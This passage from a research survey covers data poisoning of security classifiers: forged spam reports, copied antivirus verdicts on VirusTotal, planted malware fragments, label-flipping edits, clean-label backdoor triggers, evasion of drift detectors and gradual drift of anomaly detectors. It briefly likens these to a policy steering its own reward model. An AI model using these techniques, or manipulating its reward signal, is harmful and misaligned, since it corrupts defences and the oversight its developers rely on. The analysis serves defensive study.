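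Attackers can also create the correct reports they need. If the system rewards whoever reports a spam message first, spammers can send a campaign to their own accounts and report it immediately. Zheleva and colleagues suggest rewarding randomly chosen early reporters instead.

They also simulated 1,000 users, of whom 15% were attackers. The attackers sent correct reports 30% of the time to build trust and false "not spam" reports the other 70%. The simulation used a trust threshold of 0.9, and the results depended heavily on α and β:

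| Trust gained (α) | Trust lost (β) | Attackers' share of the trusted group | Honest users who became trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 8% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |

The strictest settings kept the attackers out but also excluded about a fifth of honest users, who sometimes make mistakes too. But these attackers weren't patient enough to report correctly every time. When Zheleva and colleagues made them do so, some became trusted even under the strictest settings, though attackers made up less than 20% of the trusted group.

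The researchers concluded that attackers could do no serious damage unless they controlled most of the provider's accounts. That seems too optimistic for "not spam" votes, because their system used those votes only to lower its trust in people who cast them wrongly, never to reclassify mail as legitimate. A provider that wants users to correct its mistakes has to act on some of those votes, and Zheleva and colleagues expected that trusted attackers could exploit such a system.

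Requiring several trusted users to agree makes an attack harder but also makes the system less useful. In the tests on real data, when one report was enough, a group of 34,803 trusted users caught 43.8% of the spam campaigns that had got past the provider's existing filter. The figure dropped sharply when the researchers required more than one report, because even reliable users report spam only occasionally. Honest "not spam" votes are rarer still, so the same requirement would probably leave most wrongly blocked mail in the spam folder.

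Reputation also protects less against hijacked accounts, such as those in the vote gaming attack, than against new ones, because the attacker can immediately use a good record that the real owner may have spent years building. Prakash described the same problem with senders in 2005. Spammers were already sending mail through hijacked computers on networks with good reputations, and he thought filters would have to examine message content to stop them.

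## Malware labels copied from other antivirus products

Malware detectors are also trained on votes, but most of these votes come from other antivirus products. VirusTotal scans files with the engines (scanning software) of more than 70 companies, publishes the verdicts and shares the files with security companies. Developers often label their training data by counting these verdicts and treating the result as the truth. An attacker who misleads enough engines can therefore put false labels into the training data of detectors the attacker has never seen.

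### Why developers borrow verdicts

In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues cite a figure of more than a million submissions to VirusTotal a day, far too many for analysts to label by hand. They surveyed 115 academic papers that relied on VirusTotal's verdicts. Fifty of the papers counted a file as malicious if even one engine flagged it, while 15 set the threshold at five engines or more. Verdicts often change as companies update their engines, yet 104 of the papers took them from a single scan.

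Ten papers trusted only a few reputable engines, but they had no clear criterion for choosing them and picked different ones. F-Secure, a popular choice, was less accurate than its reputation suggested, and other engines' verdicts easily influenced its own.

Antivirus companies also copy each other's verdicts, and for a time product reviews rewarded this. According to *On the way to better testing*, a 2010 post on Kaspersky's Securelist blog, magazines preferred cheap tests on as many as a million files to expensive tests on a few carefully checked ones. Testers couldn't examine that many files, so they judged most of them by where they came from and what other scanners had found. If several products wrongly flagged a harmless file, a product that correctly passed it looked worse, so a company could improve its score by copying its competitors' mistakes.

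### Experiments with harmless files

In a test presented in October 2009, a German computer magazine created one harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file.

Kaspersky repeated the test on a larger scale and showed the results to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. Its researchers created 20 harmless files, added fake detections for ten of them to Kaspersky's own product, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. Ten days later, other companies' products were flagging all ten of the files with fake detections, with as many as 14 companies flagging the same file. Kaspersky's post gives no results for the other ten files, which could have shown how often engines flag such files when Kaspersky has not. Kaspersky acknowledged that some of the detections probably came from aggressive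 heuristics, rules that flag anything that looks suspicious.

*Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a sceptical post on WeLiveSecurity, the blog of Kaspersky's competitor ESET, pointed out that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. It also raised the more worrying possibility that Kaspersky's fake detections had affected a file that Kaspersky had never labelled. At least two products had reportedly begun to flag this file, another trivial program built with the same compiler and settings.

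The two companies soon agreed on the main issue, that false positives (harmless files flagged as malicious) can spread from one company to the next. A researcher from each wrote this in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, adding that VirusTotal's operator had never endorsed using the service to validate samples.

Panda Security, another antivirus company, had better evidence of copying, because the engines repeated a specific mistake. In March 2010 Panda released a harmless program that let customers check their connection to its servers. Panda's own product deliberately flagged the program under a generic name. Panda's *Automated false positives* reports that on 20 March Kaspersky's engine wrongly identified the program as Bredolab, a family of malware that opens a back door into a computer, and that within eight weeks 14 more engines on VirusTotal were calling it Bredolab. Two of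 them also used Kaspersky's variant code, "djl".

Engines that analysed the program separately would be very unlikely to all choose the same wrong family. Two of the 14 engines belonged to McAfee, though, so the 14 did not represent 14 separate decisions. Kaspersky withdrew its detection soon after Panda published the list.

Boris Sharov, chief executive of Kaspersky's Russian rival Dr.Web, described a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web slightly modified two clean files, sent them to an antivirus testing lab and told the lab they were clean. Seven products flagged them immediately, and a week later half of the products did. Unlike Kaspersky, Dr.Web never flagged the files itself, so the false verdicts spread without a planted detection. The only source is Sharov's recollection of the test more than three years later.

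### Doctored files and the accusation against Kaspersky

The files in these experiments were useless, so blocking them harmed nobody. Other people exploited the same weakness to make antivirus products block software that customers needed.

Reuters gathered accounts of this from several companies in 2015. In March 2013, Microsoft customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined code for their printers. Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's antimalware research director, found that someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of the legitimate file. Microsoft had classified the altered copy as malicious, and its program then blocked the real file because the two looked alike. Over the following months, his team found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look bad. Avast found altered network drivers. AVG's former chief technology officer said that about four waves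 of bad samples had arrived each year for roughly four years, ending in early 2013.

Kaspersky said that it had also been a victim. In November 2012, an unknown party tricked it into misclassifying files from the Chinese company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Kaspersky Lab (2015) attributed several false positives to bad files that an unknown source uploaded to VirusTotal in 2012. Leading antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to compare the incidents and work out the motive. Since several competitors gave similar accounts, there is little doubt that someone deliberately fed them doctored files. None of them publicly identified a culprit.

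In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of being behind some of the attacks. They said that it had secretly provoked false positives in rivals' products for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said that its researchers studied competitors' software to learn how to fool it and anonymously sent doctored files to VirusTotal. They also said that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly because he thought smaller rivals were stealing his company's work.

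The allegation that Kaspersky ran such a campaign is unproven. Kaspersky denied ever doing so and described the 2010 test as a single experiment that it had made public. The former employees would not describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Sharov, who had no commercial reason to defend a competitor, doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked other companies.

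By 2015, security executives were telling Reuters that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies no longer accepted a competitor's verdict without question. VirusTotal had also begun to collect known good files from software makers. It would alert any antivirus company whose product flagged one, and tag the files so that others would not copy the mistake. *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (Grooten, 2015) reported that the project found more than 6,000 false positives in its first week, when Microsoft was the only software maker taking part.

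### How much agreement between engines is worth

Copied verdicts mislead anyone who counts them, because counting assumes that each verdict adds evidence. Suppose an engine flags 90% of malware and 1% of harmless files. When it flags a file, the odds that the file is malware rise by a factor of 0.90/0.01, which is 90. If k engines like this one make their mistakes independently and all of them flag the file, then

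$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times 90^k$$

With five engines, the factor is about 5.9 billion, but if four of them copy the first engine's verdict, it stays at 90. If 1% of the files in a collection are malware, a file with five independent flags is almost certainly malicious, whereas a file with one flag and four copies of it is slightly more likely to be harmless than malicious. Copying also means that an attacker would have to fool only the first engine.

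Real engines fall between these extremes. *MalDICT* (2023), which introduced a set of malware collections, lists several reasons why their verdicts match: some products have the same owner, some companies license their engine to others, and some products copy others' labels. In its data, 11 products used BitDefender's engine to some degree, often alongside their own technology. A single mistake by that engine could therefore produce enough flags to pass a threshold of five, or even ten.

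Zhu and colleagues tracked the verdicts of 65 engines on more than 14,000 files for over a year and found groups of engines whose verdicts closely matched. They recommend treating engines in the same group as "redundant votes" and giving each less weight.

Copying may not account for most of this agreement. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2021), which examined 25 million VirusTotal reports covering more than a decade, disputes the common view that engines agree mainly because of direct links such as copying a market leader. Zhu and colleagues warn that an engine that seems to follow another may only be slower to react to the same outside blacklist. The reason makes little difference to someone building a training set, because engines that use the same blacklist will also repeat its errors, as AI judges trained on one another's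 verdicts might repeat each other's.

### Getting harmless apps labelled as malware

Even unconnected engines can make the same mistake if they look for the same evidence. Many engines recognise malware by its signature, such as a fingerprint of a known malicious file or a string of bytes typical of one. If a harmless program contains a known signature, many engines can flag it as malware.

In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) described AndroVenom, an attack that exploits these copied labels. They hid small, inactive pieces of known malware in harmless Android apps, which caused antivirus engines to flag the apps. The learned detectors in the study did not use the part of the app that contained the added malware, so their input was the same as for the original app, but the label was now "malicious".

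The researchers uploaded 160 apps to VirusTotal after adding a piece taken from malware to each. Every app was flagged, on average by 13 of the 62 engines. As a control, the researchers submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without adding malware, and no engine flagged any. Engines also attributed each altered app to the malware family that the added piece came from, so an attacker could choose which family an app would be labeled as.

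Lan and colleagues only simulated the next stage, training on the false labels, because they did not want to pollute real data. They used about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, and five detectors. They tested an availability attack by mislabelling 1% of the training data, with thresholds that allowed false alarms on 0.1% of harmless apps. The worst-affected detector, a neural network, caught 43% of malware instead of 55%, though its results varied widely between runs. The best detector, which used decision trees, caught 84% instead of 85%.

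The targeted attack needed far fewer false labels. To make the detectors flag TikTok as malware, the researchers added five simulated variants of the app, all labelled malicious, which made up 0.015% of the training data. When the thresholds allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless apps, every detector flagged the real TikTok in at least 80% of runs, and detection of other apps barely changed. At the stricter 0.1% threshold, the success rate ranged from 0% to 90%, and one detector never flagged TikTok even after training on 1,000 variants. The researchers tested the targeted attack only on TikTok.

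A defence against mislabelled examples made almost no difference at the 1% threshold. It compares each app's label with those of the most similar apps in the training set. But the TikTok variants were most similar to one another and all had the same false label, so the comparison did not flag them.

### Changing the label in either direction

AndroVenom can make harmless apps look malicious but not the reverse, and the attacker has to know which parts of an app the detector ignores. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on Windows malware detectors that has neither limitation.

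Yang and colleagues exploit a difference between antivirus engines and learned detectors. An engine's verdict may depend on a few bytes that match a signature, while a learned detector usually combines features from much more of the file. A tiny edit can reverse the engine's verdict while barely changing the features the detector uses. If the edited file enters the training data, the detector learns the wrong label for a file nearly identical to the original. Unlike in clean-label poisoning, the label is false, but the attacker never assigns it directly.

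The researchers first tested how easily they could change the verdicts of 13 antivirus engines. On average, an engine passed 91% of the malware files they edited to look harmless. They found edits that made harmless files look malicious to only 10 of the engines, which flagged an average of 86% of those edited files.

They then chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless files as targets and added as many as 100 slightly edited copies of each to the training data of eight detectors. The detectors ranged from one that used summary statistics to others that read raw bytes or converted the file into an image. The labels came from Microsoft Defender alone in one version of the experiment and from all 13 engines in the other, where a file counted as harmless only if no engine flagged it. An attack succeeded if the retrained detector misclassified the unedited target.

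| Poisoned files per target | Share of training data per target | Share for all 60 targets | Success with Defender's labels | Success with 13 engines' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 64.58% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 79.79% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 90.63% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 94.79% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 97.92% | 92.08% |

The researchers emphasise the last result, an average success rate of 92.08% when the poisoned files for each target made up 0.06% of the training data. But the detectors had trained on the poisoned files for all 60 targets at once, which together made up 3.7% of the data. A smaller experiment suggests that the attack doesn't depend on this larger total. The researchers poisoned the data for one target at a time, first the WannaCry ransomware and then a component of Kaspersky's antivirus software. In both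 cases, 100 poisoned files were enough to fool all eight detectors.

Taking labels from 13 engines instead of one lowered the attack's success rate by only about six percentage points at the highest dose. The researchers could test their edits on every engine and put the ones that worked into a single file. Requiring several engines to agree gives little protection against an attacker who can do that, even if the engines never copy each other's labels.

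An operator who checked only overall accuracy would probably miss the attack, because the detectors' average F1 score on clean files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points from 97.43%. Yang and colleagues also tried six published defences, most of which discard training examples that look unusual. With labels from all 13 engines, the attack still succeeded 82.14% of the time against the strongest defence. They attribute this to the poisoned files resembling ordinary ones in the features the detectors use. They recommend limiting the number of near-identical files in the training data, which seems a natural response to 100 variants of one program, but they did not test it.

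On VirusTotal itself, the attack fully worked only for making harmless files look like malware. Yang and colleagues submitted 30 edited harmless files, and the average number of engines flagging them rose from 0 to 25.9, well above the usual thresholds for malware. For 30 edited malware files, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, still enough to label them malware under almost any threshold in use. The researchers estimate that small edits might fool all of VirusTotal's engines, but they have not shown this.

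Neither team showed that a real company had trained a detector on planted files. Yang and colleagues assume that the files reach the training set, and acknowledge that a careful developer might remove duplicates, rescan files later or review some by hand. The files could plausibly get there through VirusTotal, where anyone can submit files and paying subscribers can download them along with the verdicts. EMBER, a public dataset that researchers have used to train and test several malware detectors, took its labels from VirusTotal.

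## Correctly labelled samples that plant a hidden trigger

An attacker can also poison a malware detector using only correctly labelled samples, which is a form of clean-label poisoning. The attacker adds the same small pattern, called a backdoor trigger, to many harmless programs and uploads them to a service such as VirusTotal, where antivirus engines correctly label them harmless. If a detector trained on these files learns to treat the trigger as a sign of safety, the attacker can add the trigger to malware to get it past the detector.

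### The first attacks

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) tested the idea in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, using 600,000 labelled files from EMBER, a public dataset of Windows files with 2,351 features each. They built a trigger from eight of the features that most influenced a detector's output. When 6,000 harmless files with the trigger made up 1% of the training data, a decision-tree detector caught less than 3% of the malware files carrying the trigger, though it had caught all of these files before the attack. Its accuracy on ordinary files barely changed.

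In that test, the researchers could alter any feature. In a real program, most of EMBER's features are hard to control, and only 17 can change independently without breaking the file. When Severi and colleagues altered only those 17, using the same amount of poison, the detector still caught 56% to 83% of the malware carrying the trigger, depending on how they had chosen the trigger. When they altered real files, all the harmless programs kept their harmless label, but only about two-thirds of the malware still worked.

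A trigger that protects any malware also leaves traces in the model. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used a tool that inspects trained models for backdoors. It distinguished models with Severi's backdoor from clean ones with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They reasoned that malware authors have little interest in protecting anyone else's malware, so the trigger in *Jigsaw Puzzle* works only in combination with traits that one author's files already share.

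They tested it on 149,534 Android apps and poisoned 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps. Across ten malware families, the trigger got 74% to 98% of the chosen family past the detector, but only 9% to 66% of other malware. The inspection tool now scored below 0.56. These results assume the attacker has the operator's full training data and the same type of model. With a tenth of the data, success rates for three of the families ranged from 49% to 95%.

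### Why correct labels make the attack harder

A detector has little reason to learn a trigger from a file that it already recognises as harmless. Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, give this as the main obstacle to clean-label backdoors, and the usual loss function shows why. Let p be the detector's estimate of the probability that a harmless file is malware, and z the raw score from which it calculates p. Then

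$$\ell = -\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = p$$

The derivative measures how strongly training on the file changes the detector. It is more than 40 times as large for a harmless file that the detector gives an 85% probability of being malware (p = 0.85) as for one it gives 2% (p = 0.02). When Xin and colleagues added a random trigger to 1% of the training data, only 5% of triggered malware got past one neural network and 10% past another.

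Harmless files that resemble malware therefore make much better poison. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) compared eight kinds of trigger on a recent version of EMBER, again with 1% poison. When the poison was randomly chosen harmless files, 3% to 17% of triggered malware got past the detector, compared with 67% to 99% when it was malware-like ones. Random files did much better on an older version of the dataset, where the best trigger reached 78%, so the advantage of malware-like files varies with the data.

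Xin and colleagues altered harmless files to look more like malware instead of searching for suitable ones. This raised the success rate against the first network from 5% to between 65% and 73%, but against the second only from 10% to 14%. The altered files mostly kept their correct label of harmless. Five or more VirusTotal engines flagged only 1% of the 200 files that the researchers checked, although the network under attack rated them as probable malware. When the researchers used material from real malware for the alterations, five or more engines flagged 97% of the files. Most training sets would have labelled those files as malware, but this attack needs them labelled as harmless.

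The attacker also has to decide how conspicuous to make the trigger. Rare feature values are easy for a detector to learn but also easy for a filter to find. In tests by Severi and colleagues, a filter that discards unusual files removed all 6,000 poisoned files when the trigger was conspicuous, but only 204 when it imitated common combinations in harmless software. The imitation was a weaker trigger. Utomo and colleagues found a trigger that was both strong and hard to filter out. With it, 99% of triggered malware got past the detector, and the filter removed only 10% of the poisoned files. They worked with tables of feature values and did not build the corresponding programs, so some of their triggers may be impossible to put into a working file.

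### Choosing which files to label

All these experiments added the poisoned files directly to the training data. In practice, if analysts supply the labels, the operator would first have to select the poisoned files as some of the few that analysts label.

Operators can get more out of analysts' time by choosing the files on which the current model is most uncertain. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a detector on one year of Android apps. Each month they selected its most uncertain cases, added the analysts' labels to the training data and retrained. With 200 labels a month, the detector missed 9% of malware on average over the following years. The best earlier selection method missed 14%, and a detector that was never updated missed 38%.

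If the operator retrains on the files the detector is least certain about, an attacker can exploit this by making poisoned files hard to classify. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, remarks that choosing the most uncertain samples "plays right into the adversary's hands". Suppose 50 of the 10,000 files that arrive in a month are poisoned. If the operator picks 500 at random, two or three of them will probably be poisoned. If the operator picks the 500 most uncertain files and all 50 poisoned files are among them, the attacker's share of the new training data rises from 0.5% to 10%. A policy could gain similar influence over its reward model if developers sent raters the outputs the reward model was least certain about.

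The direct evidence that this works comes from image classifiers. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (2021), a model chose 500 images for labelling from a collection with about eight ordinary images for every poisoned one. All 500 were poisoned, whereas random selection would have picked about one in eight of the poisoned images. The model started with only 20 clean images, so it had little basis for choosing well.

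In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted clean-label backdoors in models that were already well trained. Their poisoned images, tuned to look uncertain, made up 0.5% to 1% of the incoming data, and the trigger worked up to 94% of the time. Their attacker could read all of the model's parameters, which someone attacking a commercial malware detector normally can't.

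### Getting past the classifier and the drift detector

Some operators use a separate drift detector, a model that flags files unlike the training data. The attacker's poisoned harmless files need to look unusual to this detector so that the operator selects them for training, but the malware that later carries the same trigger needs to look ordinary, because an analyst who inspects a flagged file will block it if it is malware.

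In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on the classifier and the drift detector together, using Windows files from the Bodmas dataset and Android apps from Androzoo. In their scenario, analysts inspect the 500 files that the drift detector ranks as most unusual from a month's intake of 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android apps. The attacker knows 10% of the files in the operator's initial training set, trains stand-in models on them and uses those models to design the trigger. An attack succeeds if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the drift detector ranks it outside the top 500.

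The researchers tried two drift detectors. One was CADE, which Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, had developed. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original features from that list. The list works like a set of coordinates. Training places files of the same class close together and moves harmless files and malware apart. For each class i, CADE compares a new file's distance from the centre of the class, d_i, with the median distance for the training files in that class:

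$$A_i = \frac{|d_i - \tilde{d}_i|}{b\,\tilde{d}_i}$$

Here b is a constant. The file's drift score is the smaller of its two values of A, so a file counts as unusual only if it fits neither class.

The other drift detector, Transcendent, measures how well a file fits the class that the model predicts for it. If 60% of the training files in that class fit no better than the new file, the new file's credibility is 0.6. If the same calculation for the other class gives 10%, the file's confidence is 1 minus 0.1, or 0.9. Transcendent multiplies the two to get 0.54 and treats the files with the lowest results as the most unusual. It measures fit by distance from the boundary between the classes. CADE may therefore rate a file as unusual, and Transcendent rate it as perfectly typical, if the file lies far beyond the usual harmless files on the side away from malware.

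The attack on Windows files was very effective against the classifier alone. With 100 poisoned files, roughly 0.3% of the training set, and the largest change the researchers allowed, the share of triggered malware that got through was 100%, 99.7% or 87.1%, depending on the attacker's stand-in model.

It is unclear how much of this success came from the poison. Yang, Lie and Papernot also added the same patterns to malware and tested it on an unpoisoned classifier, which makes this an evasion attack. The table compares the share of malware that got past the poisoned and unpoisoned classifiers, for triggers designed with a stand-in classifier. The limits for Windows files apply to features rescaled to between 0 and 1.

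| Permitted change | Unpoisoned classifier | Poisoned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, limit 0.25 | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, limit 0.5 | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| Windows, limit 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Android, up to 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, up to 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% |

The poisoned classifiers in the table had trained on 1,000 poisoned Windows files or 4,000 poisoned Android apps. Poisoning made a clear difference only when the attacker could change little about the malware. At the largest limit on changes to Windows files, the trigger fooled the classifier without any poisoning. For triggers designed with a small autoencoder, poisoning even seemed to weaken the attack, since 95.6% of the malware got past the unpoisoned classifier but only 87% to 91% got past the poisoned ones.

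### Why more poison can help the defender

More poisoned files usually make a backdoor stronger. But Yang, Lie and Papernot found that adding more could reduce the attacker's chance of getting past both models when the drift detector relied on an autoencoder.

They attribute this to the autoencoder having to rebuild every file from its coordinates. Two different files with the same coordinates would come out identical, so the autoencoder has to keep them apart. Room near the centre of the harmless class is limited, and as poisoned files fill it, the autoencoder learns to place files with the trigger further out. The attacker's malware carries the trigger too, so it also ends up further from the centre, where it is more likely to be among the 500 files that analysts inspect.

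The measured distances support this explanation in only some settings. The smaller of two autoencoders compressed each file to 8 numbers, while the larger used 128 and so had more capacity. On Windows files, when the attacker had designed the trigger with a similar autoencoder, the average distance of triggered files from the harmless centre rose from 1.15 with 100 poisoned files to 2.33 with 1,000 for the smaller autoencoder. For the larger one, it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. On Android apps, which have far more features, the distance grew for both autoencoders.

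Crowding also depends on how the attacker designs the trigger. An attacker who uses a stand-in autoencoder aims for the harmless centre, which adds to the crowding there. Triggers designed with a stand-in classifier don't aim for the centre, and their distances changed much less as the poison increased. An operator can't rely on crowding as a defence, since an attacker could use a different stand-in or send fewer files.

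To isolate the effect of the poison, Yang, Lie and Papernot assumed that every file added at retraining came from the attacker. In a real retraining round, the operator would choose from ordinary new software too, some of which also looks unusual. The experiment measures the effect of poison once it has been selected, but doesn't measure how much an operator would select. The larger amounts of poison are also unrealistic for a single round. If analysts had to check every new training file and could check 500 a month, 4,000 poisoned apps would take them eight months, and the operator would probably have retrained several times by then.

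## How far an attacker can move a detector over many retraining rounds

An attacker who can poison only one retraining round has to get every poisoned example past the current model. Over many rounds, each small success can make the next one easier, because the retrained model accepts data that the previous version would have rejected. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculated how far an attacker can move one simple detector this way, and *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) extended the analysis. The distance depends mainly on whether the detector discards old data and on the attacker's share of the new data.

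### A detector that trains on whatever it accepts

The detector looks for intrusions in network traffic, such as a web request that exploits a bug in the server. It represents each request as a point in space, with coordinates that depend on which short strings of bytes the request contains. It starts with n harmless requests, calculates their mean c, and accepts a new request x if it lies within a fixed radius r of that mean:

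$$\|x-c\|\le r$$

The accepted region is therefore a ball around the mean. Ordinary traffic changes, so the detector recalculates the mean after each new request, using only requests it has just accepted.

The attacker has a malicious request A that lies outside the ball, and wants the detector to accept it. The attacker can't alter stored data but can send new requests. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows where the mean is at all times, since anyone who can listen to the same traffic can estimate it. They measure the attacker's progress after i steps by the displacement

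$$D_i=\frac{(c_i-c_0)\cdot a}{r}$$

where c₀ is the original mean, cᵢ is the current one and a is an arrow of length 1 pointing from c₀ towards A. A displacement of 1 means that the mean has moved one radius towards A. If A lies four radii from the original mean, the attacker needs a displacement of 3, at which point the edge of the ball reaches A.

The detector discards any point outside the ball, and a point near the centre barely moves the mean, so the attacker's best choice is a point at the edge of the ball, on the side facing A. The ball then shifts slightly towards A, and the next point can be slightly further out.

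### Keeping old data or forgetting it

Suppose the attacker supplies all the new data. If the detector never discards anything, the first attack point is one of n + 1 points and lies one radius from the mean, so it moves the mean by 1/(n + 1) of a radius. The next moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points,

$$D_i=\frac{1}{n+1}+\frac{1}{n+2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n+i}\le\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

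Each attack point has less effect than the one before, because the detector averages it with more data. The attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points to reach a displacement D, a number that grows exponentially with D. Nelson and Joseph found this exponential growth in 2006.

But a detector that keeps everything also adapts more and more slowly to real changes in traffic, which defeats the purpose of retraining. Many detectors instead keep a sliding window of n points and drop an old point whenever they add a new one. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the detector subtracts one point's worth of the current mean each time. Every attack point then moves the mean by the same amount, 1/n of a radius, so

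$$D_i=\frac{i}{n}$$

Dropping a random point gives the same result on average, and Kloft and Laskov reach a similar conclusion for a detector that drops its oldest point. The table compares how many points an attacker would need against each kind of detector.

| Displacement needed | With a sliding window | Keeping all data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2n | 0.22n |
| 1 | n | 1.7n |
| 3 | 3n | 19n |
| 5 | 5n | 147n |

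With a window of 1,000 requests, an attacker needs 3,000 requests to achieve a displacement of 3, compared with about 19,000 if the detector keeps everything. But keeping old data hardly helps when the target is just outside the ball.

Kloft and Laskov also tried a seemingly safer rule, in which the detector drops the old point most similar to the new one. An attacker can choose points that replace ordinary data on the far side of the mean, even though sending many similar points should mostly replace the attacker's own. In simulations with a window of 100 points and 500 attack points, the displacement still grew linearly. It grew faster when the data had more dimensions, and with 100 dimensions this rule was less secure than subtracting the mean.

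### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

Ordinary traffic pulls the mean back towards its original position. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the new points, and the rest are ordinary points whose average stays at the original mean. An attack point moves the mean forward by 1/n of a radius. An ordinary point moves it back by D/n on average, so the pull gets stronger as the mean moves away. The expected change per new point is

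$$\frac{\nu-(1-\nu)D}{n}$$

This is positive at first and falls to zero when the two effects balance, at

$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

The expected displacement approaches this ceiling but never passes it, however long the attack lasts. In a particular run the mean can move further by chance, but Kloft and Laskov prove that the variance shrinks towards zero as the window and the number of points grow.

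The same ceiling applies if the detector retrains in rounds and replaces its whole window each time. In the first round, the attacker's points lie one radius from the mean and make up a share ν of the data, so the mean moves by ν radii. In the next round, the attacker can place points 1 + ν radii from the original mean, which moves the mean to ν(1 + ν) = ν + ν² radii from where it started. Each further round adds the next power of ν, so the total displacement approaches ν + ν² + ν³ + … = ν/(1 − ν) radii.

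| Attacker's share (ν) | Displacement after one round | After three rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.248 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 2.44 | 9 |
| 100% | 1 | 3 | none |

An attacker who controls 5% of the data gains very little by repeating the attack after the first round. An attacker who controls 90% can eventually move the mean ten times as far as in the first round. At 100%, no ordinary data pulls the mean back, so the mean moves another radius every round without limit.

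### When the ceiling fails

The ceiling assumes that the detector accepts every ordinary point, even after the ball has moved. A real detector would begin to reject ordinary points on the side away from A, which would weaken the pull back towards the original mean. If all ordinary traffic lies within one radius of the original mean, a detector with a displacement above 2 rejects all of it. From then on, the attacker supplies all the training data and no ceiling applies. In the table, the attacker with 90% of the data exceeds a displacement of 2 by the third round, so the ceiling of 9 would not protect a real detector.

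Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the detector starts to reject more than a share α of ordinary traffic, the operator restores an earlier, safe version. The expected displacement then stays below

$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With an attacker's share of 5% and a 0.5% limit on false alarms, the ceiling rises only from 0.053 to 0.058. To measure the false alarm rate, the operator needs some traffic known to be harmless. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough for a reliable estimate.

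The most important assumption is that nobody labels the points independently. The detector retrains on the requests it accepts, whether or not they are really harmless, so moving the ball helps the attacker move it again. If analysts labelled the new data without relying on the detector, an earlier shift would not get the next attack point into the training set. The result for a 100% share therefore doesn't carry over directly to a policy that generates all the data for its reward model, if raters label that data independently.

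The other assumptions matter less or favour the defender. The analysis assumes that the attacker knows the detector perfectly and can create a request at any point in the space, so it probably overstates what a real attacker could do. But it also assumes that the average of ordinary traffic stays the same. If ordinary traffic drifted towards A, the attacker would have less work to do.

### Tests on web traffic

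Kloft and Laskov tested these results on 2,950 requests sampled from ten days of traffic to a German research institute's web server, along with 20 known exploits. In one experiment, the attacker supplied all new data to a detector that kept a window of 250 requests and used the rule of dropping the most similar point. The attacks succeeded after replacing 2% to 35% of the window, or roughly 5 to 90 requests. The attacker progressed about half as fast as i/n, partly because each point had to be built out of a valid web request.

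These attacks were quick because the exploits lay just outside the ball. With a training set of 1,000 requests, the displacement needed ranged from 0.058 to 0.179, depending on the exploit. Rearranging the formula for the ceiling gives the smallest share that could achieve a displacement D:

$$\nu=\frac{D}{1+D}$$

This share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% across the 20 exploits. Simulated attacks closely matched the predictions. For an exploit predicted to require 15.2% of the traffic, an attacker with 16% succeeded and one with 14% failed. For the exploit predicted to require 5.5%, 6% was enough and 4.5% was not.

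This protects busy sites more than quiet ones. To make up 15% of the traffic, an attacker would have to send about 176,000 requests a day to a site that gets a million ordinary ones, but only about 176 to a site that gets a thousand.

### The boiling frog attack

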